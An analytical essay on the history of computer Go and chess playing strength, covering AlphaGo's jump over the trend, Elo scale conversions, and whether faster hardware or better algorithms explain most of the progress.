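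She concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but her evidence for the years before KGS is weaker. It comes from estimates by Fotland, who wrote Many Faces, and by the wiki's contributors, and Fotland warned her that the early data were poor. KGS also sets no limit on hardware, and programmers tended to bring bigger machines to the more important competitions. The rate of one stone a year therefore includes the effect of faster computers, as SSDF's chess ratings do.

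Matches against professionals provide a third measure. This table gives the first win on Wedd's list at each smaller handicap on the full board, leaving out AlphaGo:

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 stones |
| September 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 8 stones |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 stones |
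| February 2009 | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | MoGo | 6 stones |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | Zen | 3 stones |
| June 2016 | Yoko Takemiya, 6 dan | Zen | 2 stones |

First wins overstate programs' strength because they select for lucky games. Kim beat MoGo twice at seven stones within two months of losing to it at nine. The hardware also differed enormously. MoGo used 3,200 processor cores to beat Kim, and Crazy Stone used eight in both of its wins over Aoba. Still, the handicap fell from nine stones to four in under four years, which is more than one stone a year, and the amateur results also indicate that programs were improving quickly. John Tromp, a 2 dan who had bet on himself against the machines, beat Many Faces 4–0 in December 2010 and lost a rerun to Zen 3–1 in January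 2012.

Then progress slowed sharply. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a 9 dan, beat Crazy Stone when he gave it a three-stone handicap, but lost to DolBaram when he gave it four. That November Lian Xiao, a 7 dan, beat DolBaram at four and five stones and lost at six. The highest ranks programs reached on KGS had also levelled off. In early 2016 the best programs outside DeepMind were at most one stone closer to the professionals than in 2012.

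### AlphaGo

In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, by five games to none in even games on the full board. DeepMind kept the result secret until January 2016, when *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the program. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

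AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions alongside the random playouts. DeepMind trained the networks first on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. Silver and colleagues found that the networks with no look-ahead played about as well as the best earlier programs did with thousands of playouts.

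A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October, learned entirely from games against itself, starting from random play, and used a single network for both jobs. The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, except for Crazy Stone's, which is the approximate figure on a chart that DeepMind (2017) published alongside the paper.

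| Program | Even-game result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | | about 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, 3–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, 89–11 | 5,185 |

Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135, which looks like a typo for 5185. Its 89–11 result against Master doesn't show which is right, because that score corresponds to a gap of 363 points, somewhat more than either rating implies. A 50-point difference in one program's rating hardly affects a fifty-year trend.

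A bigger concern is that self-play may have inflated these ratings. Most of the games used to calculate them were between programs, many of which were versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind also included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because the ratings would have been unrealistically high without them. Those ten games constrain the ratings of the Fan and Lee versions only loosely, and those of the two later versions hardly at all.

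In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. Zero beat Master in 89% of their games, so she reasons that Zero would probably have beaten Ke Jie more often than not if Master could have won more than 11% of its games against him. By her dates, programs took over thirty years to improve from human beginner level to better than the best professional.

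### Turning stones into Elo points

Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s to about 2020, which is the most widely quoted rate for Go in rating points. Nearly all the early evidence comes from handicap games, so they had to convert it to ratings. They inferred each program's rank from the human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then looked up the European Go Federation's rating for that rank.

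The federation spaces amateur ranks 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2100 and 7 dan at 2700. The players on Wedd's list roughly fit this scale. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan, had 2547 points when he played Zen in 2015, and István Rigó, a 3 dan, had 2206. A program that needs 13 stones to play evenly against a 6 dan would be at 8 kyu, or 1300 points.

One stone is therefore worth 100 points by definition, so 84 points a year is 0.84 stones. This agrees well with Grace's figure of one stone a year, and a simple check supports it. From 1970 to 2017, 0.84 stones a year adds up to 39 stones, enough to take a 30 kyu beginner to three stones above 7 dan, about the level of a top professional.

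These points are not Elo points in the chess sense, however. In the European system as it stood until 2021, the stronger player's expected score was

1 / (1 + e^(−D/a))

where D is the difference in rating and a falls from 200 for the weakest players to 70 for the strongest. A one-rank advantage thus predicts a 62% score among near-beginners and 81% among the strongest amateurs. On the chess scale those scores correspond to gaps of 87 and 248 points. The European ratings keep the stones equal and let the winning chances vary, which is sensible for setting handicaps but means that nobody should compare 84 points a year in Go with 38 or 50 in chess.

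The handicap games are the main weakness at the bottom of the scale. HandTalk's Ing win in 1995 puts it at 8 kyu, and its loss to Gailly puts it at 22 kyu. The two versions of the program were three years apart, but the gap between them converts to 1,400 points, more than sixteen years of average progress. A single game also gives only a limit on strength, since a program that loses at nine stones might have needed ten or twenty.

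The federation separates professional ranks by only 30 points, which puts a professional 9 dan at 2940. Once programs win even games against these players, no stronger humans remain from whom to infer a rank. Thompson and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero with the leading human player, Shin Jinseo, whose rating they give as 3800. That is 860 points above the European value for his rank, so the figure must come from another scale. A line that begins with European ratings and ends with DeepMind's would rise too steeply.

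### How far AlphaGo departed from the trend

The best measurement of the jump is in stones. DeepMind had AlphaGo, running on one machine, play the leading programs of 2015. It won 494 of 495 even games. When it gave its opponents four stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A 77% score implies a lead of about 210 Elo points beyond the four-stone handicap, or most of another stone at that level, so AlphaGo was nearly five stones stronger than Crazy Stone.

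At one stone a year, this jump equals about five years of progress. That is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity in chess.

AlphaGo Fan's rating of 3,144 is about 1,240 points above Crazy Stone's. DeepMind's ratings reflect winning chances, so a stone between strong players is worth about 250 points, and the gap is again about five stones. Dividing the gap by 84 points a year gives almost fifteen years, but most of the extra ten years come from mixing two scales, because the 84 points come from one on which a stone is always worth 100.

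The stronger argument for a discontinuity starts with the slow progress just before AlphaGo. Between March 2012 and March 2016, the smallest winning handicap against a professional fell only from four stones to three. At that pace, a gain of five stones would have taken twenty years. Expectations at the time were similar: Silver and colleagues describe victory over a professional as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. AlphaGo also gained about 600 rating points in the five months between its two matches, and it passed through the human range without levelling off.

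Other people had expected superhuman Go programs fairly soon. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about a year too early. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Forecasts of a long wait have a poor record. Thompson and colleagues quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go.

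Those who doubt the discontinuity add that part of the jump came from higher spending, since AlphaGo had far more computing power and a far larger team than Zen or Crazy Stone, which one or two people developed on ordinary servers. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a set of notes on the debate, raises the question of how many versions DeepMind tried and discarded. If there were many, progress inside the company may have been gradual even though the published programs show a leap.

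Zen's results suggest that the method mattered a great deal, whatever the budget contributed. In August 2016, running without a value network on a server with no graphics card, it lost to a 9 dan professional despite receiving two stones. Later that year, with four graphics cards, it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun. In March 2017 its successor DeepZenGo and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat Ichiriki Ryo, a 7 dan, in an even game. Within about a year of DeepMind's paper, other developers had closed a gap with professionals that had barely narrowed in the four years before the paper.

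AlphaGo arrived about five years ahead of the long-term trend. The jump looked larger because it followed a stall, and anyone extrapolating from 2012 would have been badly wrong.

### Since AlphaGo

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie. In handicap games, the human now takes the stones instead of the program. In January 2018 Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won.

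KataGo is the strongest program that anyone can download. David Wu released it in 2019, and volunteers have continued to train it with games played on their own computers. Its public training site rates each new network by its games against other KataGo networks, and the best have ratings of around 14,000. These ratings can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 or Shin Jinseo's 3,800. If they were on the same scale, the gap of more than 10,000 points between KataGo and Shin would mean that Shin could expect to score about one point in 10^25 games. The KataGo scale is useful for little besides checking whether new networks are better than earlier ones.

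Handicap stones are a more believable measure. Strong players usually estimate that a top professional needs two or three against the best programs, though they base this on experience rather than a long series of matches. If they are right, the programs have gained at most about one stone on the best humans since 2018, compared with two in the two years after Lee Sedol's defeat. Some slowdown is unsurprising because even a perfect player could give a professional only a limited number of stones, and the programs may already be close to that limit.

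As with earlier programs, people can learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, and its games showed that KataGo often misjudges large groups that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the trick and in 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program well above any professional, with no handicap and no computer help during play.

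## The view that computing power explains most of the progress

The simplest explanation of the chess and Go records is that programs play better when they search more, and faster computers let them search more. People who hold this view accept that programmers found better methods, but argue that faster machines produced most of the rise in ratings and that many of the better methods would have been useless without the extra speed. Some builders of chess machines argued this as early as the 1980s. The most detailed evidence came in 2022, when Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power across sixty years of chess programs and almost thirty years of Go programs.

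### Speed as a design plan

Feng-hsiung Hsu built his chess machines partly to test the effect of computing power. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals for Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. His slides on the Deep Blue chip, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, introduce the problem of speed with a chart of chess rating against search depth.

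The Deep Blue team also planned how much hardware they would need to beat Kasparov, using the rule that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points, or about 60 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues quote the rule from a 1995 conference paper by C. J. Tan of IBM. Deep Thought examined about 750,000 positions a second and Deep Blue 200 million, or 267 times as many. That is 2.43 tenfold steps, so the rule predicts a gain of 485 points, from Deep Thought's rating of 2552 to 3037. Regan estimates Deep Blue's rating from its moves against Kasparov at 2850, with a margin of 190, so the prediction is at the very top of his range. The rule was probably optimistic at these speeds, especially since the team had also spent years improving the program's chess knowledge.

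Hans Berliner, whose HiTech came from the same university as Deep Thought, disputed the emphasis on speed. He wrote in a newsgroup exchange (Berliner and Hsu 1990) that HiTech had risen from 2150 on the US scale in 1985 to 2413 with no increase in hardware speed. He said the Deep Thought team, by contrast, believed that speed was all a program needed. Berliner was promoting his own machine, and a new program's first rating is uncertain. Still, 263 points in five years is about 53 a year from software alone, as fast as the best home computers were improving with better software and faster hardware combined.

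### Levy and Newborn's argument from search depth

Grace describes a numerical argument for the importance of hardware from a 1991 book by David Levy, who had won the ten-year bet against the computers, and the computer scientist Monroe Newborn. Levy and Newborn estimated that a program needs a sixfold increase in speed to look one ply deeper. Ken Thompson, Belle's co-designer (not the Neil Thompson of the 2022 paper), had played versions of Belle against each other that differed only in search depth, and each extra ply was worth around 200 points for versions rated between 1400 and 2000. Levy and Newborn found that the top rating among programs from 1978 to 1989 had also risen by 200 points for each ply that faster hardware had added to the search.

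A gain of 200 points for a factor of 6 is equivalent to 257 points for a factor of 10, so their figure is somewhat higher than the Deep Blue team's. If the higher figure is right, hardware explains the whole rise.

Grace replies that this implies roughly zero software progress between 1978 and 1989, which she finds implausible. The Belle matches also showed smaller gains above 2000 points, and the best programs had passed that level for most of the period. Hardware should therefore have added less than 200 points per ply, with software making up the difference. To show that software improves, Grace cites versions of Rybka from 2006 onwards, which gained about 200 points on equivalent hardware. HiTech is a better example because it gained its 263 points during the period that Levy and Newborn studied.

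A later comparison separates hardware from software more carefully and still attributes most of the progress to hardware. According to brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, Robert Hyatt ran two versions of his engine Crafty, written fifteen years apart, on the same machine. The newer one was 360 points stronger. Hyatt's experiments suggested that doubling the speed added about 80 points, and computers had become about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings or 800 points. Hardware therefore accounts for 800 of 1,160 points, or 69%. This result covers only Crafty, which other engines had overtaken by then, so software contributed more to the best program than it did to Crafty. The calculation also assumes that each doubling added the same number of points.

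### How Thompson and colleagues measured computing power

Thompson and colleagues wanted a measure that would cover the whole history of both games. For chess they used positions per second. Manso, one of the three, describes the data more fully in a 2021 undergraduate thesis on the project. The team collected records of 46 chess computers by hand from books, tournament reports, newspapers and interviews with programmers, and found speeds for 35 of them. For eight more, they knew only the search depth or the processor's speed in millions of instructions per second. They estimated positions per second for these eight from how the same figures were related in the other machines.

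This measure counts some software improvements, such as faster code for generating moves, as hardware progress. The estimates from search depth have a similar problem, because a program with better pruning searches deeper at the same speed, and the conversion treats the extra depth as extra computing power. Conversely, an engine with a large neural network appears to run on a slower computer than it does.

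For Go, Thompson and colleagues used floating-point operations per second, or flops, which measure how much arithmetic a machine can do. They took the figures for graphics cards and Google's TPU chips from published specifications. For ordinary processors, they multiplied the number of cores by the clock frequency and the number of operations per core per cycle. Flops have an advantage over positions per second because they don't depend on how well the program was written. However, they measure what the hardware could do at full capacity, and the partly random playouts of the Monte Carlo programs involve little floating-point arithmetic. Thompson and colleagues found so little information about the early machines that their Go computing data begin in 1990. The data cover 109 programs up to 2018 and, like the chess measure, leave out training compute.

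### The regressions

Thompson and colleagues used a regression to find the straight line that best fits Elo rating against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the number of Elo points associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing | 242 | 246 |
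| Standard error of that figure | 16 | 24 |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |

For chess, the line is

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second have a logarithm of 8.3, so the line gives it a rating of about 3,090.

The last row of the table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the line explains. In chess, R² is 88%, because the programs' squared distances from the line add up to 12% of their squared distances from the average rating. Thompson and colleagues attribute the unexplained 12% to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power.

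They also estimated how fast computing power grew. In chess, its logarithm rose by 0.14 a year, and 10^0.14 is 1.38, an increase of 38% a year. Multiplying this by the first slope gives the number of Elo points that growth in computing power would have added each year:

0.14 × 242 = 33.9

Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year over the same decades, so computing power accounts for about 90% of the gain and everything else for the remaining 3.7 points a year.

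Go points and chess points aren't comparable, so the near-identical slopes for the two games don't establish a general law. DeepMind's steeper rating scale probably raises the Go slope, because it was used to rate the best Go programs, which also ran on some of the most powerful computers.

If the slopes do measure the effect of computing power, gaining 1,000 points in chess would take about 14,000 times as much computing. Developers could afford such increases because each unit of computing kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect that as Moore's law (the long-running rapid growth in the capacity of computer chips) breaks down, further improvements will become too costly in many fields. They found that steady improvements in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration also took large increases in computing. Go needed far more hardware than chess to reach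 the top human level. By their rough count of processors, AlphaGo had at least 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### Explained variance and causal share

The 88% is an R², which measures how well one quantity predicts another. It doesn't measure how much of the progress hardware caused, though people often quote it that way. The wording of the paper's abstract makes this misreading more likely, since it states that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the performance improvements in the paper's five fields. MIT News repeated the range in similar words.

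Newer chess programs ran on faster computers, but they also had better pruning, better evaluation and more experienced programmers. If a regression includes only computing power, its estimate of the effect of computing power also includes the effects of these other improvements, to the extent that they rose together.

The paper's own figures show how large this effect could be. The year in which a program played explains 88% of the variation in its (logarithmic) computing power. Dividing 0.88 by the yearly growth of 0.14 gives 6.3, which means that a program with ten times another's computing power was, on average, about 6.3 years newer. If a tenfold increase in computing really causes a gain of b points, and other improvements add g points a year, the regression will find a slope of about

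b + 6.3 × g

Suppose the total gain is always 37.6 points a year, and that there is no other scatter in the ratings. The regression would then give these results for three different histories of computer chess:

| True share of computing power | Slope the regression would find | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 88% |
| Half | 252 | 97% |
| All | 269 | 100% |

Thompson and colleagues found a slope of 242, with a standard error of 16. That is closest to the slope expected if computing power had contributed nothing, and within one standard error of the slope expected if it had contributed half. The calculation is approximate, because they estimated the growth of computing power from 43 programs and its effect on ratings from 31. Nobody thinks the true share is zero, but the regression would have produced a slope near 242 and a high R² under almost any division of the progress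 between hardware and software.

A common remedy is to include the year in the regression, so that steady improvement from other sources isn't attributed to computing power. Thompson and colleagues removed the time trend from their data on oil drilling but not from chess or Go. Doing so might not have helped much in chess. The year predicts most of the variation in computing power, and only 12% is left to distinguish its effect from that of other steady improvement. The margin of error on the chess slope would therefore nearly triple.

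R² also depends on the form of the equation. The economic model that Thompson and colleagues started from uses the logarithm of output, so they ran the regressions again with the logarithm of Elo. The explained variation fell from 88% to 80% in chess and rose from 49% to 63% in Go. A version for Go in Manso's thesis gives 77%. Taking the logarithm of an Elo rating has little meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. The history of Go is the same under each equation, so the three Go percentages can't all be hardware's share of the progress.

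The 3.7 Elo points a year left over for better software are hard to reconcile with tests on fixed hardware, in which HiTech gained about 53 points a year and Crafty gained 24. In Pohl's matches, Stockfish gained 30 points a year between 2023 and 2026.

### The defence of a causal reading

Thompson and colleagues knew that their regressions couldn't establish cause and effect, so they justify their causal language with other evidence. They write that in each of their five fields, people have run experiments in which more computing improved the results. For example, the US weather agency can find out what a computer twice as fast would achieve by giving a forecast two hours to run instead of one, just as chess testers give an engine more time.

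They also point out that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on more powerful computers, when they could have kept the same performance and let costs fall. The owners are unlikely to have done this unless they thought computing power made a difference.

Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power makes programs stronger, which the other side also accepts, but neither shows that a tenfold increase adds 242 points. To measure the gain, an experimenter has to change a program's computing power and keep everything else the same. The argument from spending is also weaker for chess after 1997. Thompson and colleagues note that the cost of chess hardware peaked with the Deep Blue matches and then fell, so later developers may have been less careful to check that extra computing power was worth its price.

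Two series that both rise over time will appear related even if neither affects the other. In an appendix to the paper, Thompson and colleagues therefore used first differences, comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power from one observation to the next. This removes any steady trend that the two series share. They describe the test as demanding because programmers may need time to take full advantage of a new machine.

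In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 209 rating points, with a standard error of 37, but changes in computing power explain only 24% of the variation in rating changes. This is the paper's strongest statistical evidence that computing power affects game ratings, though it doesn't separate the effects of hardware and software when both jump together, as they did with AlphaGo.

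The result for chess is much weaker. The estimate drops from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explains 3% of the variation. According to the appendix, the relationship is statistically significant in every field, but the chess estimate misses the usual 5% standard. The chess data for this test may also contain a mistake. The table lists 82 observations, although the main regression used 31 programs, and the typical error is 1,767 points, well over half of the rise in chess ratings since 1957. The chess result therefore doesn't support the figure of 242, but it isn't reliable enough to refute it.

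### How fast computing power grew in Go

The paper contains conflicting figures for the growth of computing power in Go. One passage gives the growth since 1990 as about a hundred-billion-fold and describes this as a doubling every year. But the data end in 2018, and doubling every year for 28 years would produce only about a 268-million-fold increase.

Regressing computing power on time gives growth of 95% a year, or about 130 million-fold over 28 years, while another passage in the paper gives 390 million-fold. These figures are reasonably consistent with each other and with annual doubling, so a few hundred million-fold is the better estimate. The larger number may compare the weakest early machine with the strongest later one. Go programs ran on everything from home computers to supercomputers, and their computing power typically differed from the trend by a factor of more than eight.

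The choice of growth rate affects how much of the gain is attributed to computing power. With the rate from the regression, computing power would account for 0.29 × 246 = 71 points a year, or 85% of the 84 points that Go programs gained, though the periods don't match exactly because the 84-point figure goes back to the 1970s. A hundred-billion-fold increase in 28 years would account for 97 points a year, more than the 84 the programs gained. Even 85% is far above the 49% that people quote as hardware's share in Go. Both percentages come from the same regression but measure different things, because individual programs can be scattered widely around a line whose slope matches most of the long-term rise.

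The paper's chess figures have a similar discrepancy. It describes the growth of computing power as a hundred-million-fold in one place and 140-fold in another. Growth of 38% a year from 1957 to 2019 comes to nearly 500 million-fold, so the 140-fold figure can't describe the whole period.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a leading machine learning researcher. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a more general method that uses much more computing power eventually overtakes these programs. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. The essay does not estimate how much of the progress came from computing power.

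Sutton's first two examples are chess and Go. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. In Go, researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, and he writes that their efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse, once search was applied effectively at scale". He also credits learning from self-play. Much of the chess record supports him, including the move to brute force in the 1970s and Stockfish's later switch to neural evaluation.

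*Measuring hardware overhang*, a study of old and new chess engines, summarises Sutton as claiming that computing power contributed orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Those numbers aren't in Sutton's essay, and they don't fit his argument well. He argues that the best algorithms are those that can use more computing, so new algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search and self-play learning could still have produced large gains.

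Thompson and colleagues similarly credit computing power in their conclusion, together with the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it. Manso's thesis gives the example of an algorithm that is less efficient but performs better once enough computing power is available. Under this definition, much of what Go programs gained from Monte Carlo tree search counts towards computing power, since a 1990 home computer could not have run enough playouts. The definition is a reasonable way to describe how much progress depended on faster machines, but it doesn't show how strong Go programs would have become if computers had improved just as quickly without anyone inventing Monte Carlo tree search.

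Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, objects that Sutton's account of Deep Blue leaves out the role of expert knowledge, and he calls the machine a hybrid of search and such knowledge. Deep Blue evaluated positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Many other features came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost.

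He agrees that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go from the rules alone, supports Sutton's claim that general methods ultimately win. But he objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a 1997 program using AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

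## The view that better algorithms explain half or more

People who credit algorithms with half or more of the progress rely mostly on tests that give old and new programs the same computing power.

### Ratings on fixed hardware

Grace's evidence of software progress in Rybka is CCRL's comparison of its versions. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, had 2892 points there, and Rybka 4.1 had 3102 on equivalent hardware. She gives the difference as 204 points, but the two ratings are 210 apart. On CCRL's main list in 2013, the best engine using the same number of processors was a version of Komodo, 256 points above Rybka 1.1, or about 37 points a year from software alone. On SSDF's list, better software and faster hardware together added about 50 points a year before 2007.

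Nearly all of those 256 points came when Rybka 3 appeared in 2008, so Grace was reluctant to apply the rate to earlier decades. She argued only that, because software contributed so much in the 2000s, it would be surprising if hardware had accounted for virtually all earlier progress.

CCRL's record now covers twenty years. Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points on CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, 900 more than Rybka 1.1 had in 2013. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because Stockfish was using eight processors. Grace estimates that each doubling of processors adds 30 to 60 points, so using eight would add 90 to 180. Software would then account for 720 to 810 points, or 36 to 41 a year. The true rate is probably a little lower, because gaps between engines are larger in fast games than in slow ones.

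The rating scale may also have moved. A CCRL member explains in the forum thread *Rybka 2.32 on an Athlon 1.2 GHZ could not be that high* that the group set its scale in November 2006. It took the engines that both CCRL and SSDF had tested and set their average rating to match their average on SSDF's list. In *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025), the engine author Yves De Billoëz complains that ratings drift over the months even when a program hasn't changed. He suspects that adding new engines at the top lowers the ratings of everything below them. If he is right, Rybka 1.1 would have a lower rating today than in 2013, and the real gap would be more than 900 points.

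CCRL's hardware is not entirely fixed either. Banks says the group now uses AVX2 versions of engines where they exist. AVX2 is a set of processor instructions for handling many numbers at once, which helps with neural evaluation. No home computer had it in 2006, so part of the progress credited to software on the list depends on newer chips.

SSDF's top rating rose from 2902 at the end of 2006 to 3575 in December 2022, or 42 points a year. CCRL's rose at about the same rate, although SSDF's should have risen faster because its testers moved to much faster machines in that time and CCRL's list leaves out hardware gains. The two groups' testing conditions evidently differ too much to find hardware's share by subtracting one rate from the other.

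### Grace's overall estimate

Grace's survey covers game playing, logic problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She writes in the abstract that gains from better algorithms were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress". These are percentages of the gains from hardware, not of total progress. Her general estimate therefore gives algorithms between a third of the total, if they contributed half as much as hardware, and half, if they contributed equally.

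For chess, she calls the estimates of hardware's contribution "very noisy" but consistent with about half of all progress. Her figures for the gain from doubling a processor's speed range from 0 to 60 Elo points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would have added between 0 and 30 of the 50 points gained each year. "About half" is therefore a reasonable reading, but the data would also fit a much smaller share.

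She also attributes around half of the progress in Go to hardware, based on experiments in which doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 points, and less at higher levels. The faster program had about a 65% chance of beating its slower copy. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of Go programs doubled about once a year, which would add 100 points a year. Programs improved by about one stone a year, and a stone is worth 87 points among near-beginners and 248 among the strongest amateurs. So hardware could explain all the progress of weak programs but only about 40% of the progress of strong ones.

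### The 1990s and the 2000s

In December 2014 Constance, a student whose lecturer credited hardware for most of the progress in computer chess, asked a chess programming forum for evidence. Most replies in the thread, *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, favoured software, but only for recent years. Kai Laskos attributed most of the progress since at least 2003 to software. Steve Maughan, who writes chess engines, thought that crediting hardware had been close to the truth in the 1990s, but that search algorithms had improved hugely since 2004.

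Another participant, Dann Corbit, posted SSDF's complete list of that month, which can be used to test Maughan's claim. The list rates many programs on more than one machine, and changes in SSDF's scale don't matter because all the ratings come from the same edition. Version 6 of Rebel gained 109 points when testers moved it from a 486 to a 90 MHz Pentium. On that Pentium, version 9 was rated 34 points higher than version 6, and it gained another 82 points on a 200 MHz Pentium. Faster machines thus supplied 191 of the 225 points, or 85%. The same calculation is possible for three more programs of that period.

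For the next decade, the list has ratings for two versions of Fritz and two of Shredder on both the 1.2 GHz Athlon and the four-core Q6600. Each program has two possible values for the hardware gain, one from the older version and one from the newer.

| Program | Change of machine | Total gain | Gain from hardware | Hardware share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 to 9 | 486 to Pentium 200 | 225 | 191 | 85% |
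| Genius 3 to 5 | 486 to Pentium 200 | 141 | 119 | 84% |
| Hiarcs 3 to 6 | 486 to Pentium 200 | 224 | 161 | 72% |
| MChess Pro 4 to 6 | 486 to Pentium 200 | 201 | 142 | 71% |
| Fritz 8 to 12 | Athlon to Q6600 | 312 | 116 or 144 | 37% or 46% |
| Shredder 8 to 12 | Athlon to Q6600 | 303 | 84 or 126 | 28% or 42% |

Most of these ratings have margins of error between 15 and 30 points, so each row is approximate, but the difference between the decades is too large and consistent to be chance. Maughan was right about both periods. But part of the change came from when the testers bought faster machines. SSDF went from the 486 to the 200 MHz Pentium within a few years, while the Athlon remained its fastest machine from 2001 to 2007.

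Corbit also pointed out that Fritz gained 328 points on CCRL's list between versions 8 and 14 on the same hardware. Software therefore produced more than half of the gain in the 2000s for well-known commercial programs, as well as for Rybka and Stockfish.

### A modern engine on old computers

If better algorithms explain much of the progress, a modern engine should play well on a very old computer. An experimenter writing as hippke tested this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation function. hippke wanted to measure hardware overhang, which exists when computers could already do far more if better algorithms were known.

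For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself and older engines, limiting the number of nodes to imitate slower machines. hippke then used old benchmark results to convert the node counts into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level of 2850 points at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, which Intel introduced in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. If anyone had known how to write the program, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

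hippke put the error in the computing estimates at about 20%, and the error in the dates at up to two years. The conversion through MIPS turned out to be the weak point. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke used speeds that people had measured by running Stockfish 8 on real machines, and the date moved from 1994 to 1997. PC engines of the time reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so the modern engine was still about ten years ahead.

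The later date, 1997, may be too cautious. Stockfish 8 searched 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. In the usual three minutes for a tournament move, it would search 1.1 million positions, and hippke's own measurements put its rating at 3205 at that number. The 1997 date fits those measurements only if the engine has a few seconds for each move. Most of the measurements also came from matches between copies of Stockfish 8, which tend to exaggerate how much strength an engine loses when it has less time.

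A bigger uncertainty is how well Stockfish would run on the old machines. hippke kept the memory constant, though a 486 had much less than a modern computer. People had to recompile Stockfish without its newer processor instructions to run it on old chips. But hippke suspected that a programmer could make it a few times faster by adapting it properly to such a chip.

The result also applies only to engines with hand-written evaluation. Lc0, which uses a large neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and some networks would not fit on old machines.

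### Stockfish 3 on a newer processor

In July 2021 hippke tested how much extra computing power Stockfish 3, released in 2013, needed to match Stockfish 13, released in 2021. Between those years, the speed of a good desktop processor running Stockfish rose about eightfold, from 10 million positions a second to 78 million. hippke imitated the faster processor by giving Stockfish 3 more time in games against Stockfish 13, in sets of about a hundred games. Stockfish 3 made up 189 Elo points with eight times as much computing, and needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

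To calculate hardware's share of the progress, hippke used two estimates of the total gap between the two versions. The gap was 379 points in CCRL's ratings and 631 in the Stockfish developers' own matches. Faster hardware accounted for 50% of the first gap and 30% of the second, so hippke concluded that algorithms explained between 50% and 70% of the progress.

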